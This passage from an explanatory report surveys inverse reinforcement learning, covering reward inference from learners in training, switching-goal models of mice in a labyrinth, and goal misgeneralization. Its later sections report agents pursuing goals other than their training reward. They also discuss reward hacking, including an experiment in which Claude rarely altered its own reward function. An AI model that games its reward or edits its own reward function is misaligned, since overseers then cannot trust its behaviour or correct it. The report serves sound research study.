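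r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)]

The expectation is over the possible next states. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In each next state s′, it is the sum of π₁(a′ | s′) ln(π₁(a′ | s′)/π₂(a′ | s′)) over the actions a′, and it is zero if the two policies agree there. Jacq and colleagues prove that r̄ equals the true reward plus a shaping term and has the same best policy as the true reward.

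Once a learner has converged, π₁ and π₂ are the same, so the second term vanishes and only the logarithm of the action probabilities remains. This is much like the reward that Rawat and Rust constructed by restating an agent's habits. A learner in mid-training valued its actions as if it would keep its old policy, and the second term corrects for this. An observer who left out that term would treat π₂ as an expert's finished policy.

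Two consecutive policies of a novice therefore reveal as much about the reward as an expert's finished policy, but no more, because the limit Kang sets out for experts also applies here. This is consistent with Giles and Chan, whose learners revealed which shaping term was present because they began with estimates of zero and updated them from individual experiences, which shaping affects. The theorem assumes a learner that computes exact values before every update, so its policies don't reveal the shaping term.

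Jacq and colleagues first checked the theorem in a grid world where the observer knew both policies exactly. A uniformly random policy scored −19.7, and a single soft improvement raised the score to 0.72. They recovered a reward from that one improvement, and an agent trained on it scored 5.68, the highest score possible. When the observer also knew that the true reward depended only on the state, it could remove the shaping term and recover the true reward up to a constant.

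### Forcing one reward on every step

In practice, the observer has recordings rather than exact policies, and a single pair of estimated policies gives a noisy answer. It makes sense to combine many updates, but their answers do not match even when the true reward is constant, because Z(s) changes with every update and the shaping term changes with it. The *consistency loss* allows for this. Let r̄ₖ be the reward recovered from the k-th update. The observer looks for a reward r and a separate function fₖ for each update that make the following as small as possible:

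the sum over all updates k and all recorded moves of [r̄ₖ(s, a, s′) − r(s, a) − fₖ(s) + γfₖ(s′)]²

The functions fₖ can absorb any difference between updates that has the form of shaping. The reward r is the same for every update, so any other difference remains as error.

The table gives the scores when the observer had to estimate the policies from 1,000 moves after each update. Each score is an average over ten runs in the same grid world, where the maximum is 5.68.

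| How the learner learned | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Only the first learner updated its policy in the way the theorem requires. In all four cases the observer also calculated the reward with the wrong α, 0.7 instead of the true 0.3. It still outperformed three of the learners and came close to the fourth. As with Giles and Chan's λ, a rough model of learning was enough here.

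The method also worked on most of the simulated robots, which learned with PPO. Jacq and colleagues set the learner's first observed score to 0 and its last to 1. On this scale, the observer reached 1.54 on Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant. In these three cases, the observer began by imitating the learner's last observed policy and improved from there. On Hopper, however, it ended at −0.99, well below the learner's starting point. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the observer may have taken lying on the ground to be rewarding, because Hopper often falls over early in training and stays down.

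Late in training, a learner's choices provide less information about its reward. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a learner that picks the better of two options 99% of the time values it 4.6 higher than the other, and one that picks it 99.9% of the time values it 6.9 higher. An observer would need hundreds of choices to tell these learners apart. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study this problem for learners that choose repeatedly among slot machines, and restrict their method to the rounds in which the learner is still exploring. The method recovers how much better the learner currently believes one machine to be than another, and this belief may be wrong. For predicting the learner's next choice, the belief is more useful than the actual difference between the machines.

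Petriconi and colleagues also cite a limit that Guo and colleagues proved in 2022 for observers who do want to estimate the true payoffs. An observer's error for a machine cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner played that machine. A good learner soon stops playing bad machines, so the faster it learns, the less an observer can find out about them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove related limits for no-regret learners. These limits are relevant to whether an observer can recognise a change of goal.

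### Following the learner's gradient

Soft policy improvement never makes the policy worse, but many real learners have setbacks. Instead of soft policy improvement, the LOGEL method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* assumes that the learner moves its policy in the direction that would increase its return fastest. A step in that direction can still lower the return if it is too long.

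A list of numbers θ, the policy's parameters, determines how the learner behaves. The reward is a weighted sum of features, like the robot's As and Bs, with a list of unknown weights w. For any policy, the observer can estimate how much of each feature it collects on average. The observer can also estimate how these amounts would change if each parameter rose slightly, and the table of these rates of change is a matrix G. If the learner follows its gradient, the change in its parameters at update t is

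Δₜ = ηₜ Gₜ w

where ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

Suppose the robot's policy has two parameters. Raising the first by one unit would bring in two more As and one more B, and raising the second would bring in one more B and no As. The learning rate is 0.1, and the observer sees the first parameter rise by 0.2 while the second stays the same. This gives two equations, 2w_A + w_B = 2 and w_B = 0, so the robot values an A at 1 and a B at 0. If it had valued both items at 1, the parameters would have risen by 0.3 and 0.1.

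With many updates there are more equations than unknowns, and because of noise no set of weights satisfies them all. LOGEL takes the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors ‖Δₜ − ηₜGₜw‖², an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

ŵ = (Σ ηₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ (Σ ηₜ GₜᵀΔₜ)

Both sums run over all the updates. The solution exists only if the first sum has an inverse, and it has none if two features always rise and fall in the same proportion. For example, if every update that brought in more As also brought in proportionally more Bs, no number of updates could separate their weights.

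An observer who has only recordings must estimate the learner's parameters, its learning rates and the reward weights. LOGEL first finds the parameters that make each batch of recordings most likely. It then alternates between finding the best weights for the current learning rates and the best learning rates for the current weights, until neither changes. In this version, only the ratios between the weights are meaningful, because halving all the rates and doubling all the weights gives the same predictions.

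The researchers prove that the error in the weights shrinks with more recordings per policy. Watching more updates reduces part of their error bound, but another part shrinks only with better estimates of G. In their experiments, this second part made no visible difference.

The grid world used to test LOGEL had five regions with reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. LOGEL recovered the weights from a single update when the observer could estimate G accurately, but needed several when the estimates were noisier. It also recovered the weights of learners that used Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration, none of which follows the gradient directly. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the one learner that followed the gradient directly, and needed more updates than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration.

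On the simulated robots, the observer watched updates 10 to 20 of a learner trained with PPO. LOGEL found a good reward for both Hopper and Reacher, although new agents learned more slowly from the Reacher reward. The method of Jacq and colleagues again failed on Hopper. The comparison somewhat favours LOGEL because the researchers chose its features. For Hopper they chose just two, the distance moved and the effort exerted, while the rival method had to fit a neural network.

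The same researchers also tried T-REX with time-based ranking on these updates. It inferred a useful reward for Hopper, though worse than LOGEL's, and failed on Reacher. They call the comparison unfair because Brown and colleagues did not design T-REX for this problem. Still, the Reacher result shows that time-based ranking can fail even when the training reward is constant.

In a preliminary test with a simulated car at a junction, LOGEL ranked the four features correctly by importance, with crashes far ahead of the rest. But it overestimated the weight on time relative to crashes by a factor of about 25. A car trained on the inferred reward might accept more risk to save a second than the original learner would.

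Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, keep the gradient assumption but represent the reward with a neural network instead of hand-picked features. If a learner updates its policy after every trial, the observer has only one short recording of each policy, which is too little to estimate its parameters. They therefore use *bundle behaviour cloning*, which groups neighbouring recordings and fits one policy to each group. They then train the neural network to find the rewards that best explain how the parameters change from one group to the next.

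Larger groups provide more data but mix policies that differ more. The best size therefore depends on how fast the learner changes. Sivakumar and colleagues assume that the learning rate is small and known to the observer. They used groups of 15 in a seven-by-seven grid world, where the learner trained for 5,000 trials. An agent trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the original learner. The first 750 trials were enough to infer the reward's rough shape. The estimates were least certain for squares the learner seldom visited. Results also suffered when the observer's model of the policy was much larger than the learner's own network. Doubling the model's hidden units from 16 to 32 cut the average to 46.9.

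### The shared assumption

All these methods use equations with a single constant reward. T-REX scores early and late recordings with the same r̂. In the consistency loss, the reward stays constant while the shaping functions vary from update to update. LOGEL solves for one set of weights across all updates, and bundle behaviour cloning trains one reward network on all the groups. Giles and Chan's observer compares candidate rewards that each stay fixed while the learner's estimates change.

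The experiments did not test this assumption. Brown and colleagues trained each demonstrator with PPO on one ground-truth reward. The learners in the experiments by Jacq and colleagues, and in those on LOGEL and bundle behaviour cloning, had one reward per task, and each of Giles and Chan's simulated learners had a single reward drawn at random. The successes show that an observer can recover the reward of an improving learner that has only one, even if the observer is somewhat wrong about how the learner learns. They are not evidence that a given learner has only one reward. If the reward changed partway through the record, each of these methods would still fit a constant one.

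The experimenters also assumed that the learner's goal was the training reward. They judged most of the inferred rewards by training a new agent on them and measuring its performance on the original task. This is the right test for someone who wants a better agent, but it would not have detected a different goal in a learner like the one that hoarded keys, whose behaviour in the training mazes fitted that goal and the training reward equally well. To find the learner's goal, an observer would have to check whether the inferred reward predicts what that same learner does in situations it never trained in.

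## The view that the inferred reward must be allowed to change

Suppose the item-collecting robot prefers As to Bs for 100 trials and then Bs to As for another 100, always choosing with a reliability of β = 3. It takes the A in 95% of the early trials and 5% of the late ones, so overall it takes the two items equally often. The single reward that best fits this record gives them the same weight. That reward describes a robot that doesn't mind which item it gets, but this robot had a preference in every trial.

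The blend also predicts badly. Researchers measure prediction with the *log-likelihood*, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each action the agent took. The single reward gives every choice a probability of 50%, for a log-likelihood of −0.69. Two rewards that switch at the right trial score −0.19, which is better because it is closer to zero. Adding rewards almost always improves a model's fit to the data it was fitted on, so a fair comparison uses *held-out* recordings, which are left out of the fitting.

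Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, argue that real animals are like this robot, because fatigue, satiation and curiosity change what they want within minutes. People can change their plans just as quickly. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, give the example of a driver heading for lunch on the highway who takes another route when an electronic toll comes into effect.

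### From whole recordings to single moments

Early methods let the reward differ between recordings but not within one. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, consider a driver who takes care on the way to the store one day and rushes to a meeting on another. The observer doesn't know which trips had the same goal or what the rewards were. An observer who knew the groups could run ordinary IRL on each, and one who knew the rewards could sort the trips into groups.

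The solution is *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which starts from random rewards and alternates between the two tasks. First the observer calculates the probability that recording i came from goal j:

z_ij = ρ_j × ∏ π_j(a | s) / Z

The product runs over the moves in the recording, π_j is the Boltzmann policy for reward j, ρ_j is the estimated share of recordings with that goal, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The observer then refits each reward, weighting recording i by z_ij, and sets ρ_j to the average of z_ij over all recordings.

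If the robot's two goals are equally common, a recording with four As and one B is e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely to have come from the A goal as from the B goal. But if the robot switches goals halfway and takes five As followed by five Bs, the two goals are equally likely, and neither describes the recording.

Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) proposed dividing the observations into smaller groups and explaining each with a simple reward, instead of searching for one complicated reward that covers everything. Such methods tended to create redundant goals and switch rapidly among them, according to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023). Surana and Srivastava reduced the problem in 2014 with a model that favours keeping the current goal from one step to the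 next.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Much of the later evidence comes from an experiment in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The maze was a set of corridors with 127 nodes (63 junctions and 64 dead ends). Each of 20 mice spent seven hours in the dark with free access to the maze from its cage, and received no training. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and a port at one dead end gave them a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds. The other ten had water in their cage and got none in the maze.

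Thirst alone doesn't explain what the mice did. Mice with water at home spent 44% of their time in the maze, almost as much as the thirsty mice, who spent 47%. The thirsty mice usually left the port after drinking, to explore or go home, although they could have waited there for the next drop. Late in the night they took the shortest route on about 75% of their walks from the entrance to the water, but they still made some extremely long detours. If we assumed a constant reward for water, these detours would look like mistakes, even though the mice plainly knew the way.

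### Dynamic IRL: a changing mixture of goals

Ashwood and colleagues model the mouse's reward as a mixture whose proportions change over time. They call their method *dynamic IRL*. A *goal map* u_k gives a number to every node, so a water map might have a high number at the port and low numbers elsewhere. The reward at time t is a weighted sum of K maps:

r_t(s) = α_{1,t} u_1(s) + … + α_{K,t} u_K(s)

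The maps stay fixed while the weights α vary over time. Without this structure, the observer would have to estimate a separate reward for every node at every moment. For a 20-second recording in the labyrinth, that would mean estimating 127 × 20 = 2,540 numbers, compared with 2 × (127 + 20) = 294 for two maps and their weights.

A second assumption limits how fast the weights can move. Each follows a random walk,

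α_{k,t} = α_{k,t−1} + noise

where the noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A small σ means that thirst or tiredness changes slowly compared with the pace of individual decisions.

At each moment the mouse chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with action values that satisfy

Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ln Σ exp Q_t(s′, a′)

The outer sum runs over the possible next nodes s′, and the inner sum runs over the actions available at each. The same t appears on both sides, so the model mouse plans as if its present reward would last forever, without accounting for the fact that it will soon be thirsty or tired.

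The formula has no separate β because the weights absorb it. It would describe the robot whose β rose from 0 to 1 to 3 with a single map weighted 0, then 1, then 3, as if the robot's liking for As had grown. This is one of several limits on what an observer can identify when rewards vary over time.

The observer fits the maps and the weights in alternation. With the weights held constant, the observer adjusts the maps to raise the log-likelihood of the recorded moves, minus a penalty on large map values. With the maps held constant, the observer adjusts the weights to raise the log-likelihood minus the sum of (α_{k,t} − α_{k,t−1})² / 2σ², which penalises sudden jumps. The observer repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Ashwood and colleagues chose K, σ, the discount factor and the map penalty by trying many values and keeping those that best predicted held-out recordings.

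The researchers first tested the method on a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid world. Over 50 steps, the weight on a water map fell while the weight on a home map rose, and water stopped being the most rewarding square after about 25 steps. Using 80% of 200 recordings, the method accurately recovered both maps and how their weights changed, after the researchers allowed for constants and scale factors that cannot be inferred from behaviour. A model with two maps predicted the held-out recordings as well as one with three.

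The method uses the same weight at the same second in every recording, so the recordings of the real mice had to run in step. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips, 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. This removed roughly the first 25 trips of each thirsty mouse. This fit their aims, since their "focus is not on characterizing learning."

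For the thirsty mice, held-out performance improved from one map to two and then began to level off. One map had its high value at the water port and the other at the entrance to the home cage. Water was more rewarding at the start of a trip, and home became more rewarding after about six seconds. A third map only repeated the water map. Two maps were also best for the mice with water at home, but the map that dominated early in their trips rewarded many nodes throughout the maze and discouraged staying at the entrance. Ashwood and colleagues call it an "explore" map.

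In both groups, dynamic IRL predicted held-out trips far better than two standard methods that fit a constant reward, which supports a reward that changes during a trip. The weight on a single map can already rise and fall. Adding a second map also lets the mouse's ranking of places change, so the gain from the second map supports a change in ranking, which occurred in both groups.

### Abrupt switches

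Zhu and colleagues object that animals seem to alternate between distinct strategies instead of sliding from one to another. Their method, *hierarchical inverse Q-learning* (HIQL), models the animal as having K goals, each with its own reward, and only one is active at each step. The goals switch according to a Markov chain, with a table Λ whose entry Λ_ij is the probability of moving from goal i to goal j. This probability depends only on the current goal, so if a thirsty mouse has a 10% chance of losing interest in water at each step, that chance is still 10% after 50 steps of searching or five drops of water.

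The observer fits the model with EM, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did, but assigns goals to single steps. A forward and backward pass through each recording gives the probability of every goal at every step, based on both earlier and later moves. Each new Λ_ij is the expected number of switches from goal i to goal j divided by the expected time in goal i. IRL then estimates each goal's reward from all the steps, weighting each step by the probability that the goal was active.

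To test the methods against known goals, Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a five-by-five grid towards a destination. Each time the agent hit a barrier, it had a 30% chance of changing its policy, and if it was still under way at the eighth step, it had a 50% chance of giving up and going back. HIQL's estimate of when the agent had given up closely matched the truth. Dynamic IRL overestimated the chance that the agent had given up early on and underestimated it after the eighth step, even with σ as high as 10. When the researchers allowed HIQL only one reward, the recovered policy mixed the two goals but was closer to the policy for reaching the destination.

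The simulated agent did switch abruptly, so the design of this test favoured HIQL. HIQL also beat dynamic IRL when each had only one reward, so part of its advantage came from solving the ordinary IRL problem better. The same applies to the labyrinth, where HIQL predicted the mice's behaviour better than dynamic IRL did, and where Zhu and colleagues concluded that a step function describes the mice's changes of goal better than a smooth curve.

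The smooth curves from dynamic IRL don't show that any mouse changed gradually, because all the trips share the same weights. If every mouse turned for home abruptly, some after four seconds and others after eight, those weights would still change gradually. HIQL assumes abrupt switches, yet the probability of its "thirsty" goal also declines slowly when averaged over 200 trips.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, return to smooth change, this time because an animal can do two things at once. A mouse grooming its side, for example, may combine a grooming pattern with a turning one. Their model represents the value of each action as a weighted sum of shared patterns, or *motifs*, with weights that can vary over time. But their procedure for turning these weights into rewards is practical only when the states and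 actions are discrete, and they checked it in a grid world with nine separate tasks. For freely moving animals, they describe smooth change only in the behaviour, which could still come from a reward that switches abruptly.

### Switches that depend on the past

A mouse that has just drunk is less likely to want water, and a memoryless chain cannot represent this. SWIRL, the method introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds two kinds of dependence on the past. The chance of switching goals depends on the animal's location as well as its current goal, so a mouse at the water port can be especially likely to switch to another goal. The reward can also depend on the last few places the animal visited.

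The SWIRL study divided the records of the thirsty mice into 238 recordings of 500 steps each, compared with about 20 steps in the earlier studies. Among models with two to five goals, the one with three fitted best: water, home and exploration. In the exploration mode, the inferred reward was 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere. This makes sense given the 90-second wait. A reward that depended only on the current location could not make the port attractive to enter but unattractive to stay in. In a simulation where the reward also depended on the previous location, only the full version of SWIRL recovered the rewards accurately.

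Ke and colleagues also tested SWIRL on mice in an empty arena, using recordings of 300 successive behaviours such as sniffing, grooming and pausing. Letting the switches depend on the current behaviour improved the predictions, but letting the rewards depend on the previous behaviour made them worse. The researchers suspect this happened because they merged repeated behaviours when preparing the data, which made the time between steps uneven. Every version of SWIRL still predicted the behaviours better than models that describe their sequence without rewards.

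A longer memory requires much more computation, because SWIRL treats every sequence of recent places as a separate state. With 127 places, there are 16,129 sequences of two and about two million sequences of three. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces these sequences with a recurrent neural network, which updates a compact summary of the recording at every step. The method, PRISM, learns from the data which parts of the past matter.

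At step i, the network takes in an observation φ_i and gives each goal k a weight f(φ_i)_k. The weights add up to one. PRISM then combines them with the action the agent took, and the result is the goal's *responsibility* for that step:

responsibility of goal k = f(φ_i)_k π_k(a_i | s_i) / Σ f(φ_i)_j π_j(a_i | s_i)

where the sum runs over all the goals j. Suppose the network gives a weight of 0.6 to the robot's A goal and 0.4 to its B goal, and the robot takes a B. That choice has a probability of 5% under the first goal and 95% under the second, so the B goal's responsibility is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03), or 93%. PRISM uses the responsibilities to fit each reward and to train the network, then calculates them again.

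Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a "frustrated" version of Zhu's grid-world agent. A hidden counter went up by one at each barrier and returned to zero after a switch. The chance of switching was 15% times the count, up to 90%. PRISM's estimates followed the counter and changed sharply after repeated collisions. The table compares PRISM's errors with those of HIQL and of a single reward, all based on the same IRL solver. The error measures how far the recovered policy's values are from the true policy's, so lower is better.

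| Model | Error for reaching the destination | Error for giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL, two rewards | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One constant reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The single reward did best on one goal and worst on the other. An observer who checked only whether the agent could reach the destination would have seen nothing wrong with it.

PRISM with three goals had a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 on the 238 labyrinth recordings, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for a single reward. If these are natural logarithms per step, the models assigned the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, 48% and 42%, respectively. PRISM inferred the same three goals as SWIRL.

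PRISM's lead over SWIRL may be smaller than it looks. In the grid world and the labyrinth, the network's input at each step included the action that the model was supposed to explain. A network could therefore put all its weight on the A goal whenever its input contained an A, and on the B goal whenever it contained a B. The model would then give the robot's choice a probability of 95% whichever item it took. The probabilities of the two possible choices would add up to 190%, so a score based on such weights is not a true forecast. SWIRL's switches depend only on the previous goal and location, and it still beat the single reward, so the evidence for several goals does not depend on PRISM.

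Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They sorted the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four goals and no labels, PRISM divided the recordings into recognisable phases: moving towards or away from an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making minor adjustments. These phases need not be separate goals in the sense of this report. A person who wants only to put a cup on a shelf still has to reach for it, grasp it and carry it, so a single reward for having the cup on the shelf could produce the first three phases.

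### How many goals?

None of these methods can determine the number of goals directly from behaviour. Zhu and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter, and found two goals for each group of labyrinth mice. Ke and colleagues found three for the thirsty group, but their recordings were longer and allowed more time for wandering. With PRISM, the labyrinth score kept improving up to six goals, though more slowly after three. On the robot arm, it rose from −1.81 with two goals to −0.82 with six, without levelling off. Sheng and colleagues stopped at four because further goals picked out brief gripper movements that they could not interpret. Other methods, such as the one in Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, do not fix the number in advance, but they still need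 assumptions about how readily a new goal should appear.

| Method | How the reward changes | What the change depends on | How the researchers chose the number of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | Only between recordings | Nothing within a recording | Set it in advance |
| Dynamic IRL | Smoothly, as a mixture | Time since the recording began | Held-out predictions |
| HIQL | Abruptly | The current goal | Information criterion and ease of interpretation |
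| SWIRL | Abruptly | The current goal and location | Best fit among two to five |
| PRISM | Through weights from a network | A learned summary of the recording so far | Slowing gains and ease of interpretation |

### Competent animals and novices

All these methods assume that the agent is already good at pursuing whichever goal is active. Ke and colleagues state openly that they assume the mice acted optimally for their internal reward, because the animals learned the route to the water within the first hour. The previous section made the reverse assumption. Sivakumar and colleagues, for example, let the learner's skill change and kept its reward constant.

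Rosenberg and colleagues found that the thirsty mice made fewer wrong turns during the first hour, with the error rate falling by a factor of e, about 2.7, over roughly ten drinks. At least five of the ten mice improved in sudden jumps. One mouse found the port after 75 seconds, but its rate of drinking jumped fivefold only after 1,380 seconds in the maze. At 2,070 seconds, long direct paths to the port from elsewhere in the maze also became five times as frequent. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute such jumps to insight into the layout. A switching model that assumes competence could fit them only by changing the reward, which could wrongly suggest that the mouse had suddenly begun to care about water.

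Zhu and colleagues came close to this problem in another experiment, in which thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout after at least 20 trials, once the mouse was choosing correctly 75% of the time. Using HIQL, they identified three "intentions". The mice chose correctly 86% of the time under "exploitation" and did much worse under "disengaged" and "exploration". Exploitation became less likely just after the water moved and recovered as performance improved. The mice may have wanted water throughout and needed a few trials to find out where it was, in which case the three intentions are stages in learning about a single goal.

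An observer of a learner in training would have to model both kinds of change together, and few methods attempt this. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) does part of it. It infers a single, fixed true reward and the agent's beliefs about that reward, which change step by step. The method is meant for fields such as medicine, where knowledge and practice keep changing. The reward that best predicts the agent's choices can therefore drift as its beliefs change.

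The closest match is *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2020). As in LOGEL, the agents learn by following their gradient, but here the reward can also jump from time to time. The observer sees the agents' parameters, and so the direction of every step. The assumed learning rule lets the observer separate skill from goal, because a novice and an expert have different parameters, while a change of reward alters the direction of the next step from the same parameters.

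To turn these directions into an estimate of the expected reward R, the observer runs a random walk through the parameter space. The walk drifts in the direction nearby agents are moving, with added noise. In the long run it visits each point α with a frequency proportional to exp(βR(α)), where β is now the ratio of the agents' step size to the observer's. The logarithm of the visit counts therefore gives R up to scale and a constant. Because the observer's step size never shrinks, old evidence fades and the estimate can follow a reward that has jumped. Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse three cases, in which the reward changes more slowly than the walk, at the same rate, or faster. Their algorithm tracks the reward but does not test for when it changes.

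The method also assumes that the agents improve on the reward they train on, so it would not detect a learner that had picked up some other goal. It needs many agents with random starting points, and the observer must be able to see their parameters. An engineer with checkpoints from repeated training runs might meet these requirements, but someone studying a mouse can observe only its behaviour.

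## The view that a learner's goal may not follow its training reward

An engineer who wrote the training schedule knows what earned reward at every stage, but the learner's goals may not have followed those rewards. Training can leave behind dispositions that outlast the reward that produced them. A learner may also never have adopted the training reward as its goal, even if that reward was correct and never changed. Krishnamurthy and Yin come close to treating the rewards as the goals, without inferring the goals separately, when they assume that their agents improve on whatever reward they are currently training on.

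### A correct reward and a different goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent on a grid that earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields. These earn nothing, but when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then apples.

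The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps and tested it in episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields also does well in training. In the longer episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and the agent trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It did not ignore apples, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and a pure preference for shields. The reward was correct, and the agent was rewarded for eating some apples during training, but it had seldom faced situations where the difference between the two goals mattered.

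Another agent could see its own past rewards. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and it trained alongside a partner that always took the correct route. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that took a wrong route, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. A reward for following the partner predicts this behaviour much better than the training reward does.

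A learner's goal can also change while the training reward stays the same. A third agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so its early experience fit both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Its goal eventually caught up with the training reward, and it learned to leave the last few trees standing. An observer who knew the reward and saw the agent's score rising would have had little warning of the collapse.

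### How reward shapes a policy

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives a general reason to expect such gaps. The essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which learn without a model of the environment. In the simplest of them, the policy's parameters θ change after each action by

Δθ = η R ∇ ln π(a | s)

where η is the learning rate, R is the return that followed, and the last term is the direction in which the action becomes more likely. The return is only a multiplier. A high return makes the policy more likely to do the same thing again in similar states, but nothing in the update requires the policy to represent reward, let alone prefer it. Suppose that a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever processing got the rubbish there, such as recognising it and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that somebody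 delivers the reward by pressing a button, but it has no history of acting for the sake of the button.

One objection is that training keeps the policies that earn the most reward, so it should produce policies that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a particular object, and that object is the only red one around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success and produced people who want many other things.

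A learner might pursue what the reward function scores, such as rubbish in the bin, or it might pursue the score itself and prefer pressing the button to tidying up. The essay mainly argues that training will not usually produce a learner that cares about the score above all else. For an observer, the point about red objects matters more, because it applies to any two goals that would have earned the same reward throughout training.

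Critics reply that reward and the intended task seldom match perfectly, and that wherever they differ during training, a policy that aims at reward gets more of it. A capable learner that understands how it is graded should therefore drift towards aiming at reward, provided it sometimes tries this, since these methods update only on what the learner has done. Critics also dispute how many algorithms the original argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, some algorithms plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward, and the update above does not describe them.

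*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner's follow-up, keeps the main claims but rates reward-seeking as more likely than the original essay did. Turner had argued that a learner could hardly come to value reward early in training if it did not yet know what reward was. He has withdrawn that argument because language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. The follow-up also cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged the company's model Claude towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against one blatant kind of reward-seeking. A learner that chose ordinary actions because they score well would be much harder to identify, and Turner acknowledges that there is no reliable test for it.

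### Two goals in succession

In all these examples the training reward stayed the same. Brown and Young studied what happens when it changes. Their agents moved through random eight-by-eight mazes, which they saw as images. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal or after 200 steps. The 12 possible goal objects combined one of three colours (black, red or blue) with one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps and used a single goal object. Training on a red cross therefore did not determine whether an agent pursued red objects, crosses or only objects that were both.

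The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then made copies of each agent and trained every copy on one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue as a second goal because it would have mirrored red. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor in the maze, an object that did not affect the reward.

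For the tests, they added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They scored the objects from each agent's choices, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If V_A and V_B are the scores of two objects, the agent takes A rather than B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If object A's score is 100 points higher than the other object's, the agent takes A 64% of the time. With a 400-point lead, it takes A 91% of the time. This is the Boltzmann formula in different units. Some episodes ended before the agent reached either object, so the researchers treated "no object" as another option and set its score to zero. To measure how much an agent valued a feature such as red, they averaged the scores of all the red objects.

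Even one stage of training did not determine what an agent would value. The agent trained on red crosses went mainly for crosses, while the agent trained on red diamonds went mainly for red things. Across the 12 one-stage agents, shape usually counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But colour counted for more in a different maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

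**Old values persist.** One agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses. Afterwards it went for crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on red crosses did not have. Across the two-stage agents, the final preference for a feature that occurred only in the first goal was much stronger than in otherwise similar agents whose first goal had lacked it. These agents could still find and reach the old objects, unlike the box-stacking arm that could no longer place its first box.

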